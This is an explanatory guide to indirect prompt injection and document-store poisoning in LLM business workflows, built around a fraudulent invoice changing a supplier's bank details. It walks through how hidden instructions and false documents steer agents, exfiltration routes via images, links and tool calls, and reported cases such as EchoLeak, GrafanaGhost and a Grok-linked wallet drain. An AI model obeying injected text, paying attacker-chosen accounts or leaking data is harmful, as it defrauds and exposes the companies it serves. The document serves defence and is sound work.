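# Limiting what untrusted text can do in business workflows run by language models

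## How outside text can steer a language-model workflow

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies connect these models to their business systems so that a model can read an incoming e-mail, look up the matching records, and then send a reply, change a database entry or schedule a payment. Such a process is a language-model workflow. The model together with the software around it is often called an AI agent.

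Much of the text in these workflows comes from outsiders. Customers write support tickets, job applicants send CVs, suppliers send invoices, and anybody can publish a web page. All of this is untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered, wherever it is stored. A supplier's PDF remains untrusted after an employee files it in the company archive.

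Most untrusted content is harmless, but everything in a model's input can affect its output, so anyone who can get text into the input has some influence over what the workflow does. The best-known way to abuse this influence is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model will later read, so that it acts for whoever wrote the content instead of for its user. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Devil is in the Context* as widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents. Blocking all outside text would stop it, but would also stop most of the work, since an invoice workflow, for example, has to act on what suppliers write.

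### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a company has bought from the same supplier for years. The supplier e-mails an invoice, says it has changed banks and gives a new account number. The company's workflow reads the e-mail and retrieves the contract, the purchase order and the supplier's record, which still lists the old account. It can then update the record, schedule a payment and reply to the sender. Each of these is a consequential action, one that changes a record, moves money or sends information out.

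An e-mail giving a supplier's new bank details may be honest, since suppliers do change banks, but it may also be fraudulent. Some fraudsters now try to deceive software as well as accountants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices from October 2026 with hidden text meant for e-mail agents.

### From e-mail to tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that fits most current systems. The software around the model keeps a conversation history, a list of messages each tagged with a role. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, a user message holds the task, assistant messages hold the model's output so far, and tool messages hold whatever the company's systems returned. The software also supplies a description of each available tool and its parameters. Before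 every call to the model, it turns the whole history into a single string of text.

Documents usually enter that string through retrieval, in which the software searches a store of documents and places the results in the model's input. In the invoice workflow, the string contains the developer's rules, an employee's request to process the day's invoices, the supplier's e-mail, the contract, the purchase order and the supplier record. These texts have at least three authors, one of whom works for another company.

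The model responds to this string with either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a function with specific arguments. To schedule a payment, for instance, the model names the payment function and fills in an amount, a date and an account number. The software extracts the request from the model's output, runs the function, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

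The invoice might take six passes: fetching the e-mail, fetching the purchase order, fetching the supplier record, changing the account number in that record, scheduling the payment and sending the reply. The model and its surrounding loop make up the planner, the part of the system that chooses the next tool call. By the time the planner schedules the payment, the supplier's words have been in its input for several passes, next to the company's instructions.

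The model has no direct access to the bank account. As Costa and colleagues point out, the application is responsible for running or declining a requested tool call. Ordinary code can therefore check a payment before it goes through, without relying on the model's interpretation of the e-mail.

### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Developers train models to follow instructions written in plain language. This lets employees type requests instead of writing programs, but it also makes the models vulnerable. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the typical case, in which software adds the text of a web page or e-mail to the user's request and feeds both to the model. If an attacker wrote part of that text, the model may treat that part as a legitimate instruction. Even a plain text file can carry such an attack.

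SQL injection is an older security problem that looks much the same. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a programmer pastes whatever visitors type into a website's search box straight into an SQL command, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The programmer fixes the command in advance, leaving a gap for the visitor's text, and passes that text to the database separately as a value. The database engine then cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

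Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. As in SQL injection, data becomes an instruction. Databases have parameterised queries to prevent this, because the engine handles commands and values by different routes. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far. The role tags in the conversation history are part of that text, so they make the model more likely to give the developer's words priority but don't force it to.

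David C instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so a company should expect some risk to remain after every precaution and design the system to limit the damage. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. According to the post, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites but before most of them had fixed the weakness. David C worries that companies are now repeating this pattern with language models.

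This judgement covers only current models. Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that represents data differently from instructions by rotating the numerical vectors that stand for the data's tokens. This helps a model avoid executing injected instructions, but it doesn't provide the guarantee a database gives. *ASIDE* also cites earlier experiments in which none of the tested models reliably separated instructions from data, and neither careful prompting nor extra training solved the problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) still traced the vulnerability to applications that mix developers' instructions with third-party text and have no reliable way to keep them separate.

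Even with better architecture, a further difficulty would remain, because nobody can separate data from commands by looking at a document alone. The programmer of a search box knows in advance that the visitor's text is only ever a value, but in office work the role of a piece of text can depend on the user's task. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing a sentence that tells the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is part of what the model should summarise. But if the user wanted the agent to work through the steps in the document, it should obey that sentence and send the report.

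### How the attack reaches the model

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat window. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text where the model will later find it. They observed that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so the attacker needs no access to the system. The attacker can plant the text, for example on a web page that a search will turn up, or send it directly, for example by e-mail to an inbox that a model processes. The researchers demonstrated attacks on the GPT-4 version of Bing's chat service, on code-completion tools and on their own test applications.

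These demonstrations used systems from early 2023, and they give no estimate of how often such an attack would succeed today. The description of the attacker is less dated, since Costa and colleagues assume much the same one two years later. This attacker cannot alter the company's instructions or its choice of model, but can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. The sender of the invoice is in this position, because they write the e-mail and then see whether a reply or a payment arrives.

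### Three kinds of harm

Greshake and colleagues listed many possible consequences, including data theft, fraud, the spread of malicious text from one inbox to the next, distorted summaries and loss of service. A shorter list is more useful for a business workflow. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways untrusted data leads to harm, and all three can start from the invoice.

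The planner may treat the outsider's instructions as the user's. Text in the supplier's e-mail could lead it to pay an unrelated bill or change a different supplier's record. Either would be a hijacked action, because nobody at the company asked for it. The potential harm depends on which tools the workflow can use. A workflow that can only draft replies offers an attacker little. David C advises designers to picture the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

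A workflow can also take the right kind of action based on false information. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, the company pays a real invoice, for the right amount, to the wrong person. This is called evidence manipulation, in which false or slanted content leads the model to a wrong decision without giving it an order. Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and scores one too generously because it is full of self-praise. The agent can't avoid the praise, because it has to read the paper to review it.

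The third harm is disclosure of private data. The invoice workflow can leak data because it reads a contract containing negotiated prices and can send e-mail to outsiders. An injected instruction may cause the leak, and Microsoft lists theft of users' data among the most widely reported results of indirect prompt injection. But data can also leak when nobody has hijacked the planner. Qu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent reads credentials while debugging a program and the credentials later appear in an outgoing e-mail, even though every tool call matched what the user wanted. Similarly, a helpful reply to a supplier's question about the invoice could quote a price list that the supplier should never see.

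The harms can occur together, as when a hijacked reply leaks information. Distinguishing them is still useful because a measure that prevents one may have no effect on another.

### Why blocking injected instructions leaves wrong decisions

Even a perfect filter that removed every injected instruction from every e-mail would let through the notice about the new bank account. The notice makes a statement about the world, and the workflow is there to read such statements. Microsoft makes the general point that any text included in a model's input is there to influence the output, at least potentially. The company running the workflow wants the invoice to have an effect, but only the right one.

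*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues from a similar case, in which an e-mail asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the refund is proper depends on whether the approval happened. A defence that hides all such claims from the planner also hides the genuine approvals, so the refunds stop, while a defence that lets the claims through will accept some false ones. More generally, an attacker can claim any circumstances that would make an action proper. The paper concludes that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

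They present the argument as informal, and it depends on the agent having no independent evidence when it decides. Companies often have some, perhaps an approval log or a phone number for the supplier that was on file before the e-mail came. So the argument is strong against a planner that judges the e-mail only by its text, but much weaker against a workflow that checks the claim in a record the sender cannot write to.

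A definition from Qu and colleagues helps to show why outside evidence is necessary. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. Now add to the data some content *δ* that makes no difference to the correct answer, such as self-praise in a scientific paper. The agent's judgement is sound, on their definition, if

*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

for every such addition, where *⊕* means that the content has been added to the data. This is a good test for flattery. The bank details are harder. An honest notice and a fraudulent one can be identical, word for word, and can arrive with identical supporting documents. *J* then receives the same input in both cases and, if the model is deterministic, must return the same decision, although the right decisions differ. Even a model that read with perfect care could not get both right. It would need another source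 of information.

In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to the invoice case. In what they call parameter poisoning, the agent performs the action the user asked for, but an outsider's text determines one of its details, such as the recipient, amount or location. In one of their examples, a transfer goes to an account number supplied by the attacker, although the protected payee record has not changed. They wrote 144 test cases and ran each one twice with the same user task, once with the attacker's content and once without. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that the software actually ran.

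With no defence, the attack succeeded in 93.06% of cases when the agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and in 57.64% when it ran on the older GPT-4o. Researchers designed defences such as Spotlighting and MELON mainly to stop injected instructions. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it as data, lowered the rate to 69.44% on Qwen but left it at 59.72% on GPT-4o, slightly higher than with no defence. With MELON, which checks the agent's behaviour as it runs, the rates were 79.17% and 43.06%. These results show that a defence against injected instructions can fail to stop most of these attacks. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, however, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a new system would do.

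Restricting the model to a short list of approved actions does not remove the risk either. *Poisoned into Action* (Wu, Chang and Yan, 2026) shows that a permitted, well-formed choice can still be wrong.

### Measuring attacks and finished work

Two figures recur throughout the research. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The task completion rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly. If testers send the invoice workflow 200 fraudulent e-mails and 10 of them end in a payment to the attacker's account, the attack success rate is 5%. If the workflow also handles 150 of 200 honest invoices correctly, its task completion rate is 75%.

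An attack success rate means little without the rate at which the workflow completes legitimate tasks, because a workflow that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL, which derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request so that outside text cannot change it, and applies rules to the data those calls use. On Qwen, it cut the success rate of parameter poisoning to 0.69%, but it completed only 43.75% of legitimate tasks, compared with 90.28% for the undefended agent. For a workflow that pays invoices, whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong payment costs and who handles the invoices the workflow no longer can.

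Completion rates also depend on whether testers measure them with or without an attack. Wang and colleagues' own defence, AuthorityFlow, checks whether each detail of a tool call comes from a source entitled to determine it. On Qwen, it completed 82.64% of tasks without an attacker but only 27.08% with one, even though just 9.03% of the attacks succeeded. In many of the remaining cases, the attack failed but the user's task still went unfinished, which might satisfy an outsider who only wants to delay a company's payments.

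A low attack success rate can be misleading because an attacker may try more than once. If each fraudulent e-mail has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a test suite introduced by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four office settings (e-mail and calendar work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking). The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Testers pair each user task with the attacker goals for the same setting and plant the attack in text the agent will read. Ordinary code then checks whether the user's task or the attacker's goal was achieved.

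AgentDojo deliberately uses ordinary code to score attacks, since an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model used as the grader. The code still makes mistakes. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the 160 attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful against their basic planner, they agreed with 152 of the scores. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. They suggest this is because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked, so a low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability.

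In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must pay a bill saved as a text file, much like the invoice example. But most of the suite's attacks are hijacking attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that success in such tests typically means that an explicit hostile text triggered a forbidden tool call, and Wang and colleagues had to add new cases to AgentDojo before they could measure parameter poisoning. A system can score very well on the original suite and still send the invoice payment to the wrong account.

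## Map what the workflow reads and what it can do

A company needs to know which outsiders can influence which actions before it can choose sensible defences for the invoice workflow. The team that runs the workflow can map this by listing everything the model reads and who can write to each source, then listing every action the workflow can take and every route by which data can leave the company. The team can then trace which sources can influence which actions.

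### Sources and their authors

The supplier's e-mail and the attached PDF are the obvious untrusted sources. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, adds customer records, support tickets and shared documents, and points out that an attacker only needs access to something the model will eventually read. These sources look internal because they are stored on the company's own systems, so the team should ask who could have written or altered the text before it arrived there.

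The supplier's lawyers, for example, may have drafted the contract on the shared drive. A ticket history is mostly customers' own words. Employees type most of a supplier record, but they may paste paragraphs from e-mails into its notes field. Calendars can contain outside text too. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on criminal forums, shows a malicious meeting invitation that entered the victim's calendar automatically, before they accepted it.

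Agent memory is easy to overlook. Some software saves notes from one run and adds them to the model's input in later runs. If the workflow reads a supplier's e-mail and saves a note that the supplier now prefers a different account, the supplier has in effect written to the company's memory store. Outsiders can gain similar influence when one agent passes its work to another. RK gives the example of a model that summarises an untrusted document for a second agent with write access to a live system. The document's author can then influence that system, although nobody at the company decided to trust them.

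Tool descriptions also belong on the list. If a tool comes from another company, that company's description of it is part of the model's input for every task, even one that involves no outside documents. The description may change when the tool is updated.

A source is untrusted if an outsider can write to it, or if any process that reads untrusted content can write to it. The team applies this rule repeatedly until no more sources change status. The supplier's e-mail is untrusted, so the supplier record becomes untrusted if the workflow can read the e-mail and edit the record. If a reporting agent then reads the record and saves a summary to the shared drive, the summary becomes untrusted too.

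Applied strictly, the rule marks most of what a busy company stores, but the team can be more precise by applying it field by field. An invoice date that ordinary code has checked gives an outsider far less influence than a paragraph of free text, even if both came from the same e-mail.

### Actions and ways out

The list of actions should include everything the workflow's credentials allow, even actions its designers never meant it to take. RK warns that developers often connect agents through service accounts with far more access than the task requires, because this is the quickest way to get a demonstration working. If the account that looks up supplier records can also delete them, the map should include deletion until someone narrows the account's permissions.

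The ways data can leave the workflow are harder to list, because some don't look like sending anything. Microsoft describes four. A model's answer can include an image whose web address contains private data, which the user's browser sends to the attacker's server when it loads the image. A link can do the same, but only if somebody clicks it. A tool call can send data directly, such as by writing to a public code repository. The fourth is a covert channel, in which the attacker learns something by observing whether an action happened. In the invoice workflow, a supplier who sees a payment arrive early or late could learn one bit of information this way. A payment tool that lets the model write the payment's short reference text is another way out for data.

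Text that the workflow shows to employees can also do harm. Microsoft gives the example of a hijacked assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages come from a real account, so they pass the usual checks for forged senders.

### Paths that researchers have demonstrated

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with employees' e-mails and files. Once Copilot processed an ordinary e-mail from outside, instructions injected in it could make Copilot gather sensitive data from the victim's session and send it out, without anyone clicking on anything. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, the data left through an automatically loaded image, by way of a Microsoft domain on Copilot's list of approved destinations. Anyone who assumed approved domains were safe when mapping the workflow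 would have missed this route.

The security company Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and the fix was reaching customers by June, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The flaw is rated critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers had nothing further to do, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak shows that a widely used product had a path for data exfiltration, but there is no known damage.

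GrafanaGhost used a less obvious entry point, system logs. Grafana is software that companies use to monitor their computer systems, and its AI assistant can read these logs. The logs record requests from outsiders, even though they look like purely internal data. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security got instructions into the logs through web addresses. The assistant followed them and sent out financial metrics, technical data and customer records, again through image requests. Freestone, an executive at a company that sells data-security products, reports that the flaw has since been patched and names no victims. The same article lists similar findings in Salesforce's Agentforce (ForcedLeak) and Google's Gemini (GeminiJack).

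The third case involves payments, although no money went missing. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) report in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* that their company, Blue41, tested the AI assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Blue41 found that a single €0.01 bank transfer could bring outside text into the assistant. The assistant could then deliver a phishing message to the customer, who would have good reason to trust it. Blue41 helped the bank secure the assistant. The entry point matters to a company mapping its own workflow because accounting systems also import bank transfers, along with whatever the payer wrote.

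### What other people have tried

Researchers have also searched the web for injected instructions that other people planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports the largest count. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known attack phrases, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of two other services brought the total to 15,387.

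Only 13 of these instances were attempts to get confidential data. The largest group, with 8,469 instances, told models to produce garbage, while 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 1,521 promoted a product, person or website. Some instances belong to more than one group. About 81% of those in the web archive came from the sites' own operators, many of whom apparently wanted to keep automated visitors away.

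The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, presenting each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of runs. Plain text probably had a higher rate than the other formats because stripping out a page's code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Hidden instructions are therefore likely to cause more trouble in workflows that convert documents to plain text before the model reads them. But these models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show how often hidden instructions would lead an agent to make a payment.

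Google searched the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, along with a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious examples seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google also scanned several monthly versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the rise could reflect fairly few pages.

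In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published 12 examples of pages written with more worrying aims. It also described a scam advertisement, first reported by the team in December 2025, that contained hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it. Of the injections Unit 42 detected, 6.2% were meant to cause unauthorised transactions, while 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker seems to want, because it has little information about which attacks work. It knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use.

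The following month, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani, described ten live pages, including one that tries to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani takes the exact amount and detailed instructions as evidence that the page is a working attack rather than a probe. That may be right, but a prankster could easily write an exact sum too, and Sewani doesn't identify an agent that paid. Unit 42's examples include the same website, so adding the two reports' examples together would count it twice.

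Zscaler, another security company, did test whether agents would pay. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler found on the live web. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four made the payment. The other campaign impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison. The test was small, but it supports the idea that independent evidence helps against false claims as well as injected instructions.

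None of the web scans covers private e-mail, which matters most to the invoice workflow, and the evidence there is thinner. Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools that generate malicious e-mails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. It described the techniques as still experimental and suggested that most criminals have had little reason to switch to them because deceiving people still works so well. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted in November that Proofpoint had not established widespread exploitation. But the fake invoices with hidden text that Trent described in October 2026 suggest attackers are now trying this in real inboxes.

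### Confirmed losses

Published reports of confirmed losses are much rarer. The clearest case is in the OECD's database of AI incidents. According to the entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used an encoded message on the social network X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, reports that about 80% of the money eventually came back, after holders of the token identified the attacker.

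An outsider's text caused a real loss here, but the case is a poor guide to the risk in an accounts department. The attacker sent the message to the agents instead of planting it in a document, so the case is closer to direct prompt injection than to a poisoned invoice. A company would also normally have more safeguards around its bank account than these agents had around their wallet.

Posts by Google and Forcepoint document instructions that people had placed on live web pages. Neither identifies a company whose agent obeyed them, although Freestone claims that the two had reported attacks "being executed against production AI systems in the wild". Successful attacks may well have gone unreported or unnoticed, since a hijacked agent uses the same tools and accounts as one working normally. So a company has good reason to take these paths seriously, but it has no published loss rate to use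 in a risk calculation.

### Two screening tests

A full map takes time, but two well-known tests offer a quicker first look. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An attacker who can get text into a system with all three may be able to steal the data. EchoLeak and GrafanaGhost both involved all three. The test can be applied without predicting whether a particular model will resist a particular attack, and it suggests removing at least one of the three.

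The invoice workflow fails this test because it reads a supplier's e-mail, has access to confidential prices and can reply. If the company removes the reply tool and every other way to send data out, the workflow no longer has the trifecta, but it can still pay a fraudster who sends new bank details. The test covers only data theft, and a wrong payment or a deleted record can do harm without leaking any data.

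Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers more of these cases. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The rule still applies to the invoice workflow after the company has blocked every way for data to leave, because "change state" includes making a payment. But it applies only if the payment system counts as a sensitive system. A team that thinks the second property covers only confidential data could conclude that a payment agent with no access to secrets is acceptable.

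The rule can also miss an attack when the team applies it to one session at a time. For example, the company might split the invoice work between two agents. One reads e-mails and writes the payment details to a queue, but has no access to anything sensitive. The other reads the queue and pays, but never sees an e-mail. Each agent appears to have only two of the properties, yet the fraudster's account number still reaches the agent that pays. The team can prevent this by treating the queue as untrusted, as the repeated rule for sources requires.

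An assistant that takes no actions can also pass both tests. If it reads outside text and company records but can only display answers to an employee, it has no automatic way to send data out or change anything. It can still give the employee a false account number, and the employee can then make the payment. The bunq case involved a related risk, that a customer might trust the assistant's message and act on it.

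### The invoice workflow as a table

The table below pairs each source in the invoice workflow with each of the workflow's three consequential actions. "Influence" means an outsider's text could steer the action or supply a false detail for it. "Disclosure" means private data from the source could leave through the action. Every cell with either word needs a control. The table assumes that ordinary code writes the payment reference, so the model can't put private text there.

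| Source | Who can write to it | Change supplier record | Schedule payment | Send reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | The employee | None | None | None |
| Supplier's e-mail and invoice | Anyone who can e-mail the inbox | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Purchase order | Purchasing staff | None | None | Disclosure |
| Contract on the shared drive | The supplier and company lawyers | Influence | Influence | Influence and disclosure |
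| Supplier record | Staff and the workflow itself | Influence | Influence | Influence and disclosure |
| Earlier tickets and e-mails | Suppliers, customers and staff | Influence | Influence | Influence and disclosure |
| Agent memory | The workflow, based on anything it has read | Influence | Influence | Influence and disclosure |
| Descriptions of outside tools | The companies that supply the tools | Influence | Influence | Influence |

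The entries for the purchase order are correct only if purchasing staff write the order themselves. If they paste in item descriptions from the supplier's quotation, the two empty cells in that row also need a control.

The last column shows the lethal trifecta. An instruction in the supplier's e-mail could make the reply disclose prices from the contract. The payment column involves no disclosure, so checking for the trifecta would not reveal the risk there.

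Controls are necessary in 19 of the 24 cells, because the planner sees all these texts together. The easiest way to reduce that number is to remove sources and actions the task doesn't need. The workflow can usually process an ordinary invoice without the ticket history, so the software could retrieve that history only when a supplier asks about an earlier problem. Automatic replies are harder to remove, because someone would then have to answer suppliers by hand.

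Of the remaining cells, the company should start with those in the payment column, because a payment to a fraudster can be impossible to recover, while a misleading reply may just be embarrassing. It also has to look at how the columns connect. In the invoice example, the new account number moves from the supplier's e-mail into the supplier record, where the payment tool reads it. If the company checks only that the payment matches the record, the fraudulent payment will pass, because the workflow has already changed the record. The company needs to check the new number before it enters the record, or keep it labelled as unconfirmed and taken from an e-mail.

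## Control what enters the document store and what is retrieved

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software collects a company's documents, splits them into passages and builds an index of those passages. When a task comes in, the software searches the index, ranks the results and inserts the best few into the model's input.

The search usually matches passages by meaning. During indexing, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software later turns the query into a vector too and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Closeness measures only relevance. A forged notice about a supplier's bank account is as relevant to a question about that account as a genuine one, and the most relevant passage may come from a contract the user has no right to read. The company therefore has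 to record trust and permissions itself and apply them during indexing and search.

### How few false documents it takes

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack that plants false texts in the store to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. It succeeded 90% of the time with five false texts per question in a store of millions of texts. Later researchers found attacks that need only one document. *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark of 13 such attacks and seven defences, in which systems built on Claude models resisted much better than others. According to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), combined defences did better than single ones in that benchmark but still left some risk.

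*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested only the search stage. For each of 623 queries from two public test collections, the study added five documents aimed at that query, which made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection. With older search methods, a standard score for the quality of the top ten results fell by 40% to 61.5%. On one collection, the share of queries with any relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. The study didn't test the model's answers, so it doesn't show how many would have been wrong. It does show that false documents can fill half of the top ten results for a question an attacker targets, even when about 99.9% of the store is clean.

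### Decide what may enter

The strictest admission rule is a list of approved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one on a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The list held a hash of each official document, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. With no defence and five false passages per question, the system gave the attacker's value in 33 of 150 cases. A filter then dropped every retrieved passage, true or false, from an unlisted document, and caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Another defence, which checked answers against the evidence they cited, mostly worked by refusing to answer. Setups that included it refused 69% to 80% of poisoned queries and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones.

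The filter had a gap. During indexing, the system also built a graph of the things the documents mentioned, with a short description of each, but it did not record the source of these descriptions. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of the 16 cases where this was measurable. False text got through the same way. He recommends enforcing admission before indexing, so that nothing is derived from an unapproved document. This would have a drawback that the experiment did not measure. Leaving out the amendment did no measurable harm because its wording leaked through the graph. With the gap closed, users would have to wait for someone to approve each amendment.

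An approved list suits contracts and payment policies, but not incoming invoices, which outsiders write every day. The company can instead keep two stores: a reference store that only named staff can add to, and an intake store for e-mails, invoices and tickets. To answer a question about payment policy, the workflow then searches only the reference store, so it can't retrieve a supplier's e-mail. The workflow may read documents in the intake store, but may not treat them as trusted. Moving a document from there to the reference store requires an endorsement, which is a decision by an authorised person or rule to treat untrusted data as trusted.

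Rules that judge documents by their wording are less dependable. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that shared too many words with the query. This could remove the most blatant false documents, but it could also sharply reduce legitimate results, since relevant documents share words with the query too. Re-ranking the results for variety left the queries just as exposed to false documents. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against false documents and concluded that near-perfect detection scores largely reflect how researchers built the test documents. Twelve of the evaluations did not report how many legitimate documents the filter would reject at the setting used.

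### Keep the record of origin outside the text

Splitting a document into passages can remove the evidence of where each passage came from. A passage from the middle of a long contract, for example, has no letterhead, date or signature. The software should therefore attach a record to every passage that identifies the document and gives its version, author, uploader, arrival date and expiry date. The author and uploader need separate fields because they are often different people.

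This record must sit where the document's text can't change it. If the software reads the author's name from the page, anybody can pose as the finance department by writing "Finance Department" at the top. Wu and colleagues use a registry that the system maintains and never shows to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends preserving the record of origin through every later stage, including summaries and final answers. For example, a summary of an e-mail thread should name everyone who wrote in the thread.

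Expiry dates limit how long a false document can do harm, and also remove genuine documents that are out of date. A store can hold different official editions of building guidance, or both old and new contracts. The system described by He failed on both questions about which official document governed a value. He recommends that answers state the edition and start date they rely on, which also lets readers spot an outdated edition.

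### Search only what the user may read

Permissions limit what a search can disclose to each user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may read claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The search must return only the claims she may read, and there are three common ways to build this in.

- **Filter during the search.** Each passage carries its access rights, and the search skips those the user can't read. Most stores support this, but a change of policy means updating every affected passage.
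- **Keep separate indexes.** Each group of users searches its own index. This gives the strongest separation but duplicates whatever several groups share.
- **Filter after the search.** The store returns everything, and other software removes what the user may not see. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because a single failure puts the forbidden passage in front of the model.

The book's own example filters both during and after the search and keeps a separate index for its most restricted documents.

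The way software enforces permissions also affects speed and storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that filtering out unauthorized passages after the search wastes most of the search on text the user can't read, and can miss relevant passages unless the software fetches many extra results. If each role has its own index, a passage shared by ten roles takes up ten times the space.

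*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which permission checks inside the database engine cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only about two queries, so the stronger reason to use these checks is that the engine never returns a row that the rules forbid. The rules still depend on correct labels, and the survey reports that some defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong. It also cites a filter for confidential company material whose detection rate fell to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

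Choosing whose permissions to use is difficult in the invoice workflow, because an accounts employee can read every supplier's contract but the workflow may send its reply to one supplier. While the workflow handles that supplier's invoice, it should search only that supplier's documents, and ordinary code should set this limit from the matched supplier record. An instruction in the e-mail then cannot bring a competitor's prices into the model's input. The supplier's own contract may still contain internal notes, which need a separate restriction.

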